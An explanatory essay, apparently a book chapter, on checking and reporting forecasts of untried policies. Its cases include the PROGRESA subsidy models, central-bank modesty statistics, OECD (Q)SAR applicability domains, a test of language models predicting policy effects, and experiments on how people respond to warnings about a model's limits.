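### A school subsidy that no family had received

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Payments rose from 70 pesos a month in third grade to 255 for girls and 225 for boys in ninth grade. To evaluate the programme, officials randomly assigned 506 villages either to receive it or to wait.

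Schooling had been free, so the policy lever stood at zero in every earlier record. No curve fitted to past subsidies could help, because there weren't any. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, got around this with some algebra. Suppose a family has income y, and its child can either attend school (s = 1) or work for a wage w (s = 0). With a subsidy τ for attendance, the family can spend

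y + w(1 − s) + τs = (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s)

The right-hand side is the budget of an unsubsidized family with income y + τ and child wage w − τ. If the subsidy affects families' choices only through money, this family will make the same choice as the subsidized one.

In the data, the median family income was 660 pesos a month and the median wage a son could earn was 550. To predict how a family with these values would respond to a subsidy of 200 pesos, the analyst looks at unsubsidised families that earn about 860 in villages where the wage is about 350. The data included such wages, the lowest being 330. Predicting the response to a subsidy of 300 would require villages with a wage of about 250, and there were none.

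This lets researchers count the children a forecast can't cover. Todd and Wolpin found that about 11 percent of children lay outside the support at the actual subsidy. None did at half the subsidy, but at one and a half times the subsidy, more than a third of the girls and more than half of the boys did. The subsidy had never varied in the data, but once theory translated it into wages and incomes, subsidies up to a certain size were quite close to the data.

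In an earlier paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin used a much more detailed structural model, in which parents plan births, schooling and child work over their whole lives. They fitted the model only to families without the subsidy, again relying on variation in child wages. The table shows the results of both methods for children aged 12 to 15.

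| Rise in attendance or enrolment (percentage points) | Forecast | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Girls, structural model | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys, structural model | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls, matching families | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Boys, matching families | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The structural forecasts are ranges because the researchers made them for three groups of families, and they measured the experimental effect in three ways. The two papers also used somewhat different samples, so their experimental results differ.

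These are good forecasts for a measure nobody had tried, but some of the agreement hides errors. Matching was nearly right for boys overall because its estimate was 4.9 points too low at ages 12 to 13 and 4.1 points too high at ages 14 to 15. The structural model predicted that 77.1 percent of boys in subsidised villages would attend school, and 76.3 percent did. Yet it overstated the subsidy's effect on boys, partly because it underestimated attendance without the subsidy. In villages still waiting for the programme, it predicted that 68.8 percent of boys would attend in 1998, and 72.5 percent did.

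The matching method also assumes that every child is either at school or at work. At age 15, 44 percent of girls were doing neither. For a family whose daughter stays at home, the match is wrong, because the unsubsidised family it is compared with has an extra τ to spend. This makes staying at home look too attractive, and may be one reason the forecast for girls aged 14 to 15 was too low, at 9.9 points against 14.8. The structural model allows for children at home, but only by assuming an exact form for parents' preferences.

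Both methods treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso. Economists who later fitted a different model to the experiment's results found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in child wages would have. This suggests that the assumption was probably false, although it was good enough to produce a useful forecast.

After checking the structural model, Todd and Wolpin used it to redesign the programme. They predicted that paying only from sixth grade upward, at 1.43 times the original rates, would raise the gain in schooling by about a quarter at a similar cost. The experiment didn't test that schedule, and it couldn't show how a permanent national programme would affect wages. If child wages rose by 25 percent as children left work, the predicted gain would shrink to 85 percent of its original size for girls and 69 percent for boys.

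### Electricity use without the new prices

Prest, Wichman and Palmer (2023) compared machine-learning predictions with a randomised experiment in electricity pricing. According to Kasahara and colleagues, the three researchers trained models on consumption from before the experiment, predicted what consumption would have been without the new prices, and recovered the experiment's estimate of the prices' effect.

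This is a success for machine learning, but it involved much less extrapolation than the other two cases. The model only had to predict consumption under the old prices, which were in its training data. Meters measured the response to the new prices. The prediction relied on the assumption that, without the experiment, the relationship between consumption and its predictors would have stayed the same. The method can measure the effect of a price only after a utility has tried it.

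Prest and colleagues also suggest that predictive accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether a model will recover a policy's effect. Suppose new prices cut average consumption from 100 units to 95, and two models estimate the saving by predicting what consumption would have been at the old prices. A model whose predictions for individual customers are off by 20 percent, but right on average, will still estimate a saving of 5. A model that is always 3 percent too low will predict 97 and estimate a saving of 2, even though its individual errors are much smaller.

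### How representative are the successes?

The rail and subsidy cases show that extrapolation to a new measure can work when researchers can use theory to express the measure as a new combination of familiar quantities, but they don't show how often it works. Todd and Wolpin's reviews of earlier work mention only a handful of similar tests, including a housing subsidy, a bonus for early retirement and a Canadian programme for people leaving welfare. In the retirement case, a structural model predicted departures from one firm better than a standard statistical model did. Researchers and journals are probably more interested in forecasts that came true, so the published cases may well be the better ones.

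Rail offers a less selective record. In 1989, Don Pickrell reviewed all ten federally funded US rail projects then in operation and found that forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65 percent, according to Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART's own planners expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. It adds that few later rail forecasts came close, even though McFadden's methods were available to everyone.

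I would not blame all of this on extrapolation.

The federal government had ranked projects by projected ridership relative to cost, which gave cities a reason to make optimistic forecasts. The ten projects therefore show how well official forecasts performed, but not how well an impartial model would have done.

The researchers did not commit to their forecasts before the results were known. Train calculated the BART shares after the service had opened, although the weights came from the earlier survey. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model without the subsidised families, but other economists had already published the experiment's results by 2000. Todd and Wolpin warn that researchers often adjust a model until it fits, which weakens any later test on the same data. There is a similar but milder concern when the results have already been published. Registering a forecast before the policy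 starts would remove it.

### Language models and results they may have read

A language model can also forecast the effect of a policy when asked. In May 2026, Yanjie He's *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* tested such forecasts on 40 real policies whose effects researchers had measured by credible methods, in studies dating from 1990 to 2020. The models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers.

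The models were right 98.7 percent of the time on the 14 yes-or-no questions, but answering "no" every time would have got at least 13 of the 14 right. On the other 26 questions, which asked whether an outcome rose, fell or didn't change significantly, the models were right 69.3 percent of the time.

Some of the findings contradict what most people would expect. For example, when daycare centres introduced fines for late pickup, more parents came late. Averaged over all models and prompts, accuracy on the three-way questions was almost the same for counter-intuitive findings (69 percent) as for obvious ones (68.2 percent). Accuracy on the counter-intuitive three-way questions varied far more between models. GPT-5.2 got 94.5 percent right, Sonnet 73.5, Opus 64.8 and GPT-4.1 43.2, while guessing would get 33.

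Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on the three-way questions from 72 to 93.1 percent. The gain was 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings and 13.8 for counter-intuitive ones. The prompt helped in both groups, and the counter-intuitive group contains only eight questions, though the study calls the result a paradox. Accuracy fell to 34.2 percent when a different prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. If an official includes a hunch in the question, the model may therefore repeat it as a forecast.

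Asking each question ten times and taking the majority answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Agreement between answers is therefore a poor sign of reliability, as it was for ensembles of neural networks.

It's also unclear how much of this was forecasting. The study deliberately chose well-known findings that were probably in the models' training data. If a model remembers a share m of the results and gets a share q of the rest right, its accuracy is

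m + (1 − m) × q

A model that remembered 54 percent of the results and guessed the rest at random would score 69 percent, which is the average score in this study. On new policies, where it could only guess, it would score 33 percent. The study found no link between how often a finding is cited and how often the models got it right, and presents this as evidence against simple recall. But all the findings were prominent, so the comparison is weak evidence about obscure or new ones.

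A fairer test would use experiments whose results appeared after a model's training ended. The publication date alone isn't enough to identify them. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) contains structural forecasts that were already in a 2002 working paper, so the training data of a model trained between those dates could have included the results of a study that looked new. Even a new experiment may closely resemble old ones, as another trial of school subsidies would, so testing extrapolation also requires policies unlike those in the literature. The test would also have to cover the size of effects, since a finance ministry needs to know more than whether revenue will rise.

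### What observed deaths can confirm about the opioid simulator

The opioid model Policy4OOD forecasts deaths and searches for better laws, but only its forecasts can be checked against recorded outcomes. Ma and colleagues trained the model on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on deaths in 2023 and 2024, under the laws that states actually had. Its average error was about 5 percent lower than that of the best competing model. The test on unseen states, described earlier, also used real laws and deaths.

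Neither test shows that the model has learned what laws do. When Ma and colleagues removed all information about policies, the average error rose by only about 8 percent. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from past deaths, economic conditions and other non-policy data. Even that increase may not reflect the effects of laws, because a state's laws also help identify the state.

The what-if results can't be checked against real outcomes. Tennessee passed only one relevant law during the period, a reform of addiction treatment and recovery housing. In the simulation, removing it adds about 62 deaths over six months, while replacing it with a Kentucky law on recovery housing prevents about 46. Passing the Tennessee law six months earlier increases deaths significantly. Ma and colleagues suggest that hasty regulation could push people towards other drugs. That's possible, but a model that had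 learned the wrong response could produce the same pattern.

They say that nobody can directly validate these results, which aren't rigorous causal estimates. Instead, they base the model's credibility on its forecasting accuracy. The shipping study gives reason to doubt that forecasting accuracy is enough, because its models had similar accuracy but gave opposite advice about speed.

The search for better laws has the same weakness. For Tennessee it picked the law that the state passed. Ma and colleagues count this as a success, but the match doesn't show that the law saved lives, and the months in question were part of the training period. For Virginia the search rejected the state's own two laws in favour of a Pennsylvania budget act and a West Virginia law that reorganised a drug policy office. The simulator predicts fewer deaths under that combination, but Virginia didn't adopt it, so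 there is no death count to compare with the prediction.

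## How central banks and regulators report distance from the data

Officials have to make decisions before they can compare a forecast with its outcome, so they need the forecast to come with a warning if it goes far beyond the data. Central-bank researchers have tried to express that warning as a single number. Chemical regulators expect developers to state in advance where a model applies, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains the problem in a few sentences.

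### The modesty statistic

A central bank may want to forecast how the economy would respond to a particular interest rate path. Its staff can use a model that splits each past rate change into a response to the state of the economy and an unexplained part, called a policy shock. They then add the policy shocks needed to keep the rate on the proposed path. If those shocks are much larger or more one-sided than past ones, the plan is far from the data, even if the interest rate itself stays within its past range.

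Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, divide the effect of a policy intervention into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people keep believing that the central bank behaves as it used to. The expectations-formation effect comes from people revising that belief, which is the problem Lucas raised. A linear model fitted to one stable period of policy captures only the direct effect.

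Their modesty statistic compares the direct effect with its usual variation. For a plan lasting K months,

η* = Σ Cₛ εₖ₋ₛ / √( Σ Cₛ² )

where εₖ₋ₛ is the policy shock in month K − s of the plan, measured in standard deviations, and Cₛ is the effect of a one-standard-deviation shock s months later on the variable of interest, such as prices. Both sums run from s = 0 to K − 1. The top line is the plan's direct effect after K months, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of the effect that ordinary shocks would have had. Leeper and Zha call a plan modest if η* is between −2 and 2. Ordinary shocks would produce a value outside that range about 5 percent of the time.

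Duration has a large effect on η* because shocks in the same direction add up, while ordinary shocks partly offset one another. If a shock moves prices permanently and by the same amount from the first month, every Cₛ is equal and cancels out, so a shock of size e in each of K months gives η* = e√K. A shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation is unremarkable in any one month, but repeated for 48 months it gives η* = 4.6.

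Leeper and Zha's most surprising example is a plan to hold the federal funds rate, which the US Federal Reserve steers, at its September 1990 level of 8.20 percent for four years. This would have required shocks that grew over time and averaged more than two standard deviations in the final year. The statistic was −7.1 for output, −4.5 for prices and 6.7 for unemployment. The plan would have passed a range check on the interest rate, since 8.20 percent was the current rate. But the Federal Reserve normally changes its rate as the economy changes, and the plan would have required it to stop. This matters for official practice because in 2000 the Bank of England was publishing forecasts that assumed a constant rate for more than two years.

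A plan to raise the rate by half a point in October 1990 and another quarter point for the next three months was modest, with no value beyond 1.5. Even so, the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 was 53 percent under this plan, compared with 27 percent under the path the Federal Reserve actually followed.

### Small lasting changes and large brief ones

Leeper and Zha simulated an economy to find out when the linear forecast fails. In the simulation, the central bank switches at random between slow money growth, averaging about 3 percent a year, and fast growth, averaging about 13 percent. People see how much money the bank creates but not which regime it is in, so they update their beliefs about the regime each month. The policy adviser's model assumes the slow regime will continue.

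The table gives the results after 48 months. All the effects are in standard deviations of the direct effect, so the first two columns are the modesty statistic.

| Plan | Direct effect, prices | Direct effect, output | Expectations effect, prices | Expectations effect, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock of 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.50 |
| Shock of 8 for 4 months | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
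| Shock of 1/3 for 48 months | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| Shock of 2/3 for 48 months, similar regimes | 4.54 | 3.32 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Shock of 0.2 for 48 months, people already expect fast growth | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.48 | −2.01 |

The plans in the first two rows have the same total size, 32 standard deviations. Under the sustained plan, people gradually conclude that the bank has changed regime, and the probability they give to slow growth falls from 98 to 4 percent. This change in beliefs cancels the whole direct effect on output, so the linear forecast is badly wrong. Under the brief plan, people are soon almost certain that the regime has changed, but they change their minds when the shocks stop. Four years later hardly any of the expectations effect remains. Leeper and Zha conclude that a small persistent change is more likely to make a linear model inaccurate than a large brief one.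 This conclusion depends on the horizon, because the brief plan also has large expectations effects during the first few months.

The statistic isn't a reliable guide to these failures, though. The brief plan has the table's highest value for prices but almost no expectations effect. The values in the fourth row are as high as those in the first, even though the two regimes are so similar that a change in beliefs would hardly matter. These false alarms mainly make the adviser somewhat less confident in a good forecast.

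The last row is more worrying. Both values are well below 2, but output falls by two standard deviations because people start out believing that the bank is in the fast regime and slowly change their minds. Leeper and Zha suggest checking for this situation by calculating the statistic for the preceding years' shocks. When they did so for January 1994, all three statistics were between 1.7 and 2 in absolute value. They still trusted their forecasts, partly because the model's estimated responses had been very stable over time. That seems a fair judgement, though it relied on more than the statistic.

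### Testing forward guidance

Forward guidance is what a central bank says about the future path of its interest rate. The models that many central banks use can give absurd predictions of its effects. *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models* (Harrison, 2014) cites a study in which a model predicted that announcing a rate 4 percentage points lower for two years would immediately raise annual inflation by around 50 percentage points.

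Harrison, at the Bank of England, applied the modesty idea to a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1984 to 2008. The test covers growth and inflation together:

M = dᵀ Ω⁻¹ d

Here d lists the announcement's effects on the two variables in the first quarter, and Ω is the covariance matrix of the effects that people in the model expect policy news to have. M is therefore a squared Mahalanobis distance. With two variables, the probability of a more unusual result is exp(−M/2), so a 5 percent threshold corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.4.

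The table shows this probability for several announcements at the start of 2009. In the middle column, the bank gives news only about the quarters in which it promises a particular rate. In the last column, it can give news about all of the next three years.

| Announced interest rate | News about the promised quarters only | News about all three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points below forecast for one year | 0.73 | 0.74 |
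| 0.125 percent for one year | 0.0008 | 0.037 |
| 0.125 percent for two years | 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.125 percent for three years | 0 | 0 |

The small cut is clearly modest, but none of the promises to hold the rate at 0.125 percent passes the test for modesty at the 5 percent level. Harrison chose that level to be lenient, given the financial crisis.

The differences between the columns show how much the effect of the promise depends on what people expect after it ends. The two-year promise raises GDP by about 6 percent at its peak in the first version and about 1 percent in the second, in which people expect somewhat higher rates later. Both versions have the same interest rate for the first two years. Describing the proposal only as "two years at 0.125 percent" would therefore leave out much of what determines its distance from the data.

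Harrison also adjusted the announcements until they just passed the test. This eliminated the enormous booms, in some cases by letting the rate rise before the promised date. But with news about all three years, the two-year promise passed only after its initial effect on inflation had roughly doubled. A plan that passes can have larger effects than one that fails because the test depends on the combination of growth and inflation. The original combination was unusual because inflation rose so little.

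The Federal Reserve kept its rate at about 0.125 percent for more than five years from early 2009, although it didn't promise this at the start. A low probability in this test means that a model fitted to the bank's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would happen if the bank adopted the policy, not that the bank won't adopt it.

### Translating distance into a biased coin

The modesty statistic deals with policy shocks, but a scenario may also involve an oil shortage or a fall in demand. Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, propose a measure that covers every shock in the model. They compare the distribution of shocks that a scenario requires with the ordinary distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

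z = ½ [ tr(Σ) + μᵀμ − nh − ln det(Σ) ]

The model has n variables and the scenario lasts h periods, so there are nh shocks. The shocks the scenario requires have averages μ and covariance matrix Σ, while ordinary shocks have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no correlation. If the scenario changes only the averages, z is half the sum of their squares. Moving one shock's average by one standard deviation gives z = 0.5, and moving ten gives z = 5.

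Few people would know whether a z of 5 is large, so the researchers translate it into a coin. The divergence between nh flips of a fair coin and nh flips of a coin that lands heads with probability q is −(nh/2) ln(4q(1 − q)). Setting this equal to z and solving for q gives

q = ½ ( 1 + √(1 − exp(−2z/nh)) )

A value of 0.5 means that the scenario needs nothing unusual, and values near 1 mean that it is very far from ordinary experience. For a model with 7 variables and a scenario of 8 quarters, nh is 56. A z of 0.5 then gives

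q = ½ ( 1 + √(1 − exp(−1/56)) ) = 0.57

and a z of 5 gives 0.70.

The comparison is between 56 flips of a biased coin and 56 flips of a fair one. A coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time would give about 39 heads, and a fair coin gives that many or more only about once in 400 attempts. A coin with q = 0.57 would give about 32 heads, which a fair coin reaches or exceeds about one time in six. A report that gives q without the number of flips could easily make an extreme scenario look mild.

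Antolin-Diaz and colleagues calculated q for plans that the Federal Reserve might have considered at the end of 2019. Cutting the rate to 1 percent and holding it there for two years gave 0.83, which they describe as unlikely but not completely implausible. Making up for several years of low inflation within five years gave 0.73.

They also report a value of 1 for the plan to hold the rate at 1 percent when they treat the path as certain. Any path treated as certain would get this value, because some combination of shocks would then have no variation and z would be infinite. The value therefore gives no information about how extreme the plan is.

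Another difficulty is that q depends on the size of the model. If a model has 28 variables instead of 7 and the extra shocks behave normally, a z of 5 gives a q of 0.60 instead of 0.70, although the policy is just as unusual. The formula divides by nh because otherwise q would approach 1 for almost any scenario in a large enough model. But this means analysts can't safely compare q across models of different sizes.

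Ranking plans by the coin measure can also give a different order from ranking them by the harm they do to a forecast. In a six-variable model over 48 months, Leeper and Zha's sustained plan has a z of 10.7 and a q of 0.63, if the variances stay at their usual values. The brief plan has a z of 128 and a q of 0.88, because squaring the shocks gives far more weight to the four large ones. By this measure the brief plan is much further from the data, even though the sustained plan did far more harm to the four-year forecast of output.

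### Scenario tools that use machine learning

Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025), in *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, extend these scenarios to models that learn curved relationships from data. Their main example adds up 250 small decision trees for each variable. They acknowledge that highly unusual scenarios can still change people's behaviour, but argue, without testing it in the main text, that a flexible model is probably more robust to this than a linear one.

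It reports credible ranges, which are intervals that should contain the outcome with a stated probability if the model is right. It does not give an overall measure of plausibility like the coin. In one application, the researchers forecast the US economy under an adverse scenario based on the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test for banks. Allowing the model to treat some past quarters as outliers roughly halved the predicted peak contraction. The difference between these two reasonable versions of the model is probably more useful to a decision-maker than either version's range.

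In another application they do describe distance for one variable, an index of financial stress. They raise it by about 1, 3 and 6 standard deviations, where 3 is comparable to the 2008 financial crisis. The 5th percentile of predicted growth falls from about −5 percent to −7 and then −12.5 percent. Within each simulated version of the model, the first-quarter response is linear in the size of the stress. The trees determine the response in later quarters, and their predictions level off beyond the highest stress in the data. The forecast for extreme stress therefore depends on two different extrapolation assumptions, and the credible range doesn't show either of them.

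Such tools could report more. The method already simulates the shocks behind each scenario, so an analyst could probably compare them with ordinary shocks, much as with a linear model.

### The domain of applicability in chemical regulation

Regulators have gone furthest with predictions about chemicals. Companies can sometimes use a (quantitative) structure–activity relationship model, or (Q)SAR, to predict from a substance's structure whether it is toxic. In 2004 the OECD agreed five principles for using these models in regulation. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability."

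The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes a model's applicability domain as the range of chemical structures and responses within which the model predicts with a given reliability. Developers can define the domain with ranges, distances or lists of chemical classes, as long as an assessor can work out how a particular substance relates to it.

The framework then separates the model from the prediction, because even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction. An assessor has three main possibilities:

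- If the substance is inside the domain, the assessor goes on to check the prediction's reliability.
- If it is clearly outside, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction.
- If it is near the edge, the decision depends on the reliability check.

In one OECD example, a model was developed for certain classes of organic chemicals. A substance from another class should count as outside the model's scope even if all its measured properties are within the model's ranges. This rule catches substances that a simple range check would pass, but only if the developer knew which classes to exclude.

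In the reliability check, assessors consider how well the model predicts similar substances and whether the result agrees with other evidence. They can grade the uncertainty on each point as low, medium or high, and some points carry more weight than others. The acceptable total uncertainty depends on the purpose of the prediction. The framework advises particular care when a model that works by recognising dangerous fragments predicts that a chemical is harmless, because the relevant fragment may have been absent from the data used to build the model. The error was similar in the sepsis programs that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

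A developer can often improve a model's measured accuracy by declaring a narrower domain, so accuracy and domain have to be reported together. Checks by someone other than the developer also help. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) doesn't expect companies to submit the OECD checklist, because regulators will complete it themselves. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, published in 2024, adds a form for results that combine several predictions. According to the UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, assessors generally combine model results with experimental data.

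Policymakers could borrow much of this, but they would find it harder to disregard a prediction. A chemical regulator can often ask for a laboratory test instead, while a budget office usually has to produce a figure even when past experience doesn't cover the proposal. The OECD allows an exception when nobody can run an experiment but an assessor still needs a number, and a budget office would usually fall under that exception.

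### What the EU's AI Act will require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities and limits, its expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Use far outside the training data seems to be one of those circumstances.

These duties don't apply yet. A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that industry and member states had doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that the delay doesn't change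 the substance of the Act's risk-based framework.

The Act will probably cover only some of the models that guide policy. The stand-alone high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A program that scores individual suspects could easily fall into it, but a model that forecasts the revenue from a new tax probably wouldn't.

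Article 13 also differs from the OECD's framework. The provider writes the instructions before anyone asks about a particular proposal, and the article doesn't prescribe a measure of distance or a warning for each prediction. An official could receive excellent instructions and still get a forecast with no warning that the proposed levy is five times higher than any in the data.

### How a budget office puts it in words

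CBO's warning about its tariff model, described earlier, is a good example. Unlike a modesty statistic or a coin, it gives the reason for doubt and identifies the assumption that matters, which is how strongly buyers respond. But readers can't tell from it whether the November 2025 estimate of $3 trillion in deficit reduction could be off by 5 percent or by half.

An office could add a range by varying the assumption it has named. Suppose one foreign supplier faces a tariff that its competitors don't, and the tariff raises its relative price by the same percentage. With CBO's long-run elasticity of 5, a 5 percent tariff reduces purchases from that supplier relative to its competitors to 1.05⁻⁵, or 78 percent, of their original level. A 25 percent tariff reduces them to 33 percent.

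If the true elasticity could be anywhere from 4 to 6, the result at a 5 percent tariff lies between 75 and 82 percent. The same uncertainty about buyers matters much more at a 25 percent tariff, where the result lies between 26 and 41 percent and the error could be about a quarter of the central estimate. These ranges assume the elasticity is the same at every tariff, so they cover only part of the uncertainty CBO describes.

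### Comparing the formats

The proposed landfill levy of 50 euros, with past levies of 0 to 10, can illustrate the main options.

| Format | What the decision-maker sees |
|---|---|
| Number | The levy is 13.6 standard deviations above the past average |
| Pass-or-fail flag | Outside the range of past levies |
| Masked map or chart | The forecast line stops at 10 euros |
| Range | The waste index will be between 0 and 80 |
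| Sentence | No city has charged more than 10 euros, and the forecast assumes that each further euro has the same effect |

A number is the most convenient format for comparing many proposals, and the only one here that a search algorithm could turn directly into a penalty that grows with distance. But readers need a familiar scale to interpret it, and Leeper and Zha's simulations show that a larger number doesn't always mean a worse forecast. A flag is easier to read and can trigger a rule, as it does for chemicals. But it doesn't show how far a proposal is from the data, so levies of 10.50 and 50 euros get the same flag.

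Masking is stricter because it withholds the figure, so nobody can quote it. Environmental scientists can leave a map blank outside the area of applicability. Masking suits a map with thousands of predictions, most of which are usable. For a single proposal, it would leave the minister without an estimate, even though theory still gives some information about a levy of 50 euros.

A range is the only format that expresses uncertainty in the same units as the decision. If waste could fall by between 20 and 100 percent, an official can ask whether the levy would still be worthwhile at 20. But the ordinary confidence interval is also a range, and for this levy it was only 4.9 points either way because the calculation assumed that the straight line was correct. A range therefore needs a sentence stating its assumptions, and that sentence has to stay with the figure, which is difficult when a newspaper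 or another department copies only the headline estimate.

For one large proposal, a range with its main assumption stated beside it seems most useful. When an algorithm compares thousands of proposals, nobody can write a careful sentence about each, so a number or flag is more practical. The few proposals that reach a minister could then be reported with a range and a stated assumption.

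## Experiments on how people respond to warnings about a model's limits

A range with its main assumption stated beside it gives readers two different pieces of information. The range covers the values that are likely if the model is right, and the statement describes the evidence behind the model, for example that no city has charged a landfill levy above 10 euros.

Researchers have shown thousands of people estimates with ranges, but mostly to see whether they still trust the number. The few experiments on warnings about the evidence measure people's decisions, but on much simpler tasks than policymaking.

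### Ranges, hedges and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested the common fear that admitting uncertainty destroys trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

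The table pools the four online experiments. Effects are in standard deviations, compared with showing the estimate alone.

| Effect on | Range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent to an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (0.19 standard deviations) and had no detectable effect on trust. The word "estimated" alone made no clear difference to perceived uncertainty or trust. In the experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the number less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

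These results should reassure a statistics office, which wants to keep its readers' trust, but they are less helpful for extrapolation. An official should trust a forecast for a levy of 50 euros less than one for a levy of 5 euros, so a fall in trust may be the right response. The experiments also used figures about the past and present, not forecasts.

A widening range may not work as a warning. In the second experiment, some readers saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but this hardly changed how much uncertainty they perceived. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. Printing the range for a familiar levy next to the range for the proposed one might help.

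The warning in these experiments was also vague and gave no reason for the doubt, so we can't assume that a specific warning, like the one the Congressional Budget Office attaches to its tariff model, would reduce trust as much.

### Do people notice unfamiliar cases without a warning?

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested how people use a model on cases unlike its training data, a situation that Chiang and Yin (2021) call covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!* For two tasks about defendants, Liu, Lai and Tan trained models only on people aged at least 25 or 26 and then included younger defendants in the test. For a third task, guessing someone's profession from a short biography, they trained the model on longer biographies. Each task had 1,296 online workers, who each judged ten cases like the training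 data and ten unlike it.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and models worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

People who worked with the model did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. On unfamiliar defendants, they did about as well as the model, largely because its accuracy had fallen to little better than chance.

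People agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants seemed to recognise that the model was less reliable on these cases, but I doubt the data show that. In the task about release terms, agreement also fell significantly among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so distrust of the model can't explain the whole fall. In the profession task, agreement was slightly higher on unfamiliar cases.

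Some participants could change a defendant's age or record and watch the prediction change, much as an official might use a policy simulator. In the two defendant tasks, this made them more likely to call the model's help useful, but it didn't make them more accurate.

In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin (2021), *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who can't see how well a model performs rely on it more when it agrees with them. Nobody has feedback on an untried policy, so an official may trust a forecast because it matches a hunch.

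### Warnings that a case lies outside the data

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reports the most direct test. They expected people to make similar adjustments to an AI system's predictions whether or not a case resembled the training data. Suppose the predictions are usually 2 too high in familiar cases and 10 too high in unfamiliar ones. Someone who always subtracts 6 will usually be off by 4 in both.

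Participants behaved roughly like this. Those who faced both familiar and unfamiliar cases deviated from the best possible prediction by 143 to 176 percent more than those who faced only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases reduced the deviation by 35 percent, an endorsement on familiar cases reduced it by 28 percent, and both together reduced it by 49 percent. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that the messages still worked in a third experiment, where some cases were only just outside the training range.

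That is a large benefit for a simple message. But if the 49 percent reduction applied to the first experiment, people facing a mix would still deviate about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as people facing one kind of case. The researchers could also calculate the best adjustment for their task. With a levy of 50 euros, a warning gives the official reason to be less sure of the forecast, but nobody knows how far to adjust it or even in which direction.

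Telling people how good a model is overall can also help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies in game-show transcripts with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and people didn't know its quality, they did worse than they would have done alone. This drop in performance disappeared when they were told how good the adviser was.

People don't always make good use of information about a model's limits. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76 percent of the time. They were right only 49.8 percent of the time after seeing its answers, so most would have done better by copying them. Explanations didn't raise their accuracy further. The sample was small, about 27 people, judging by the reported statistics.

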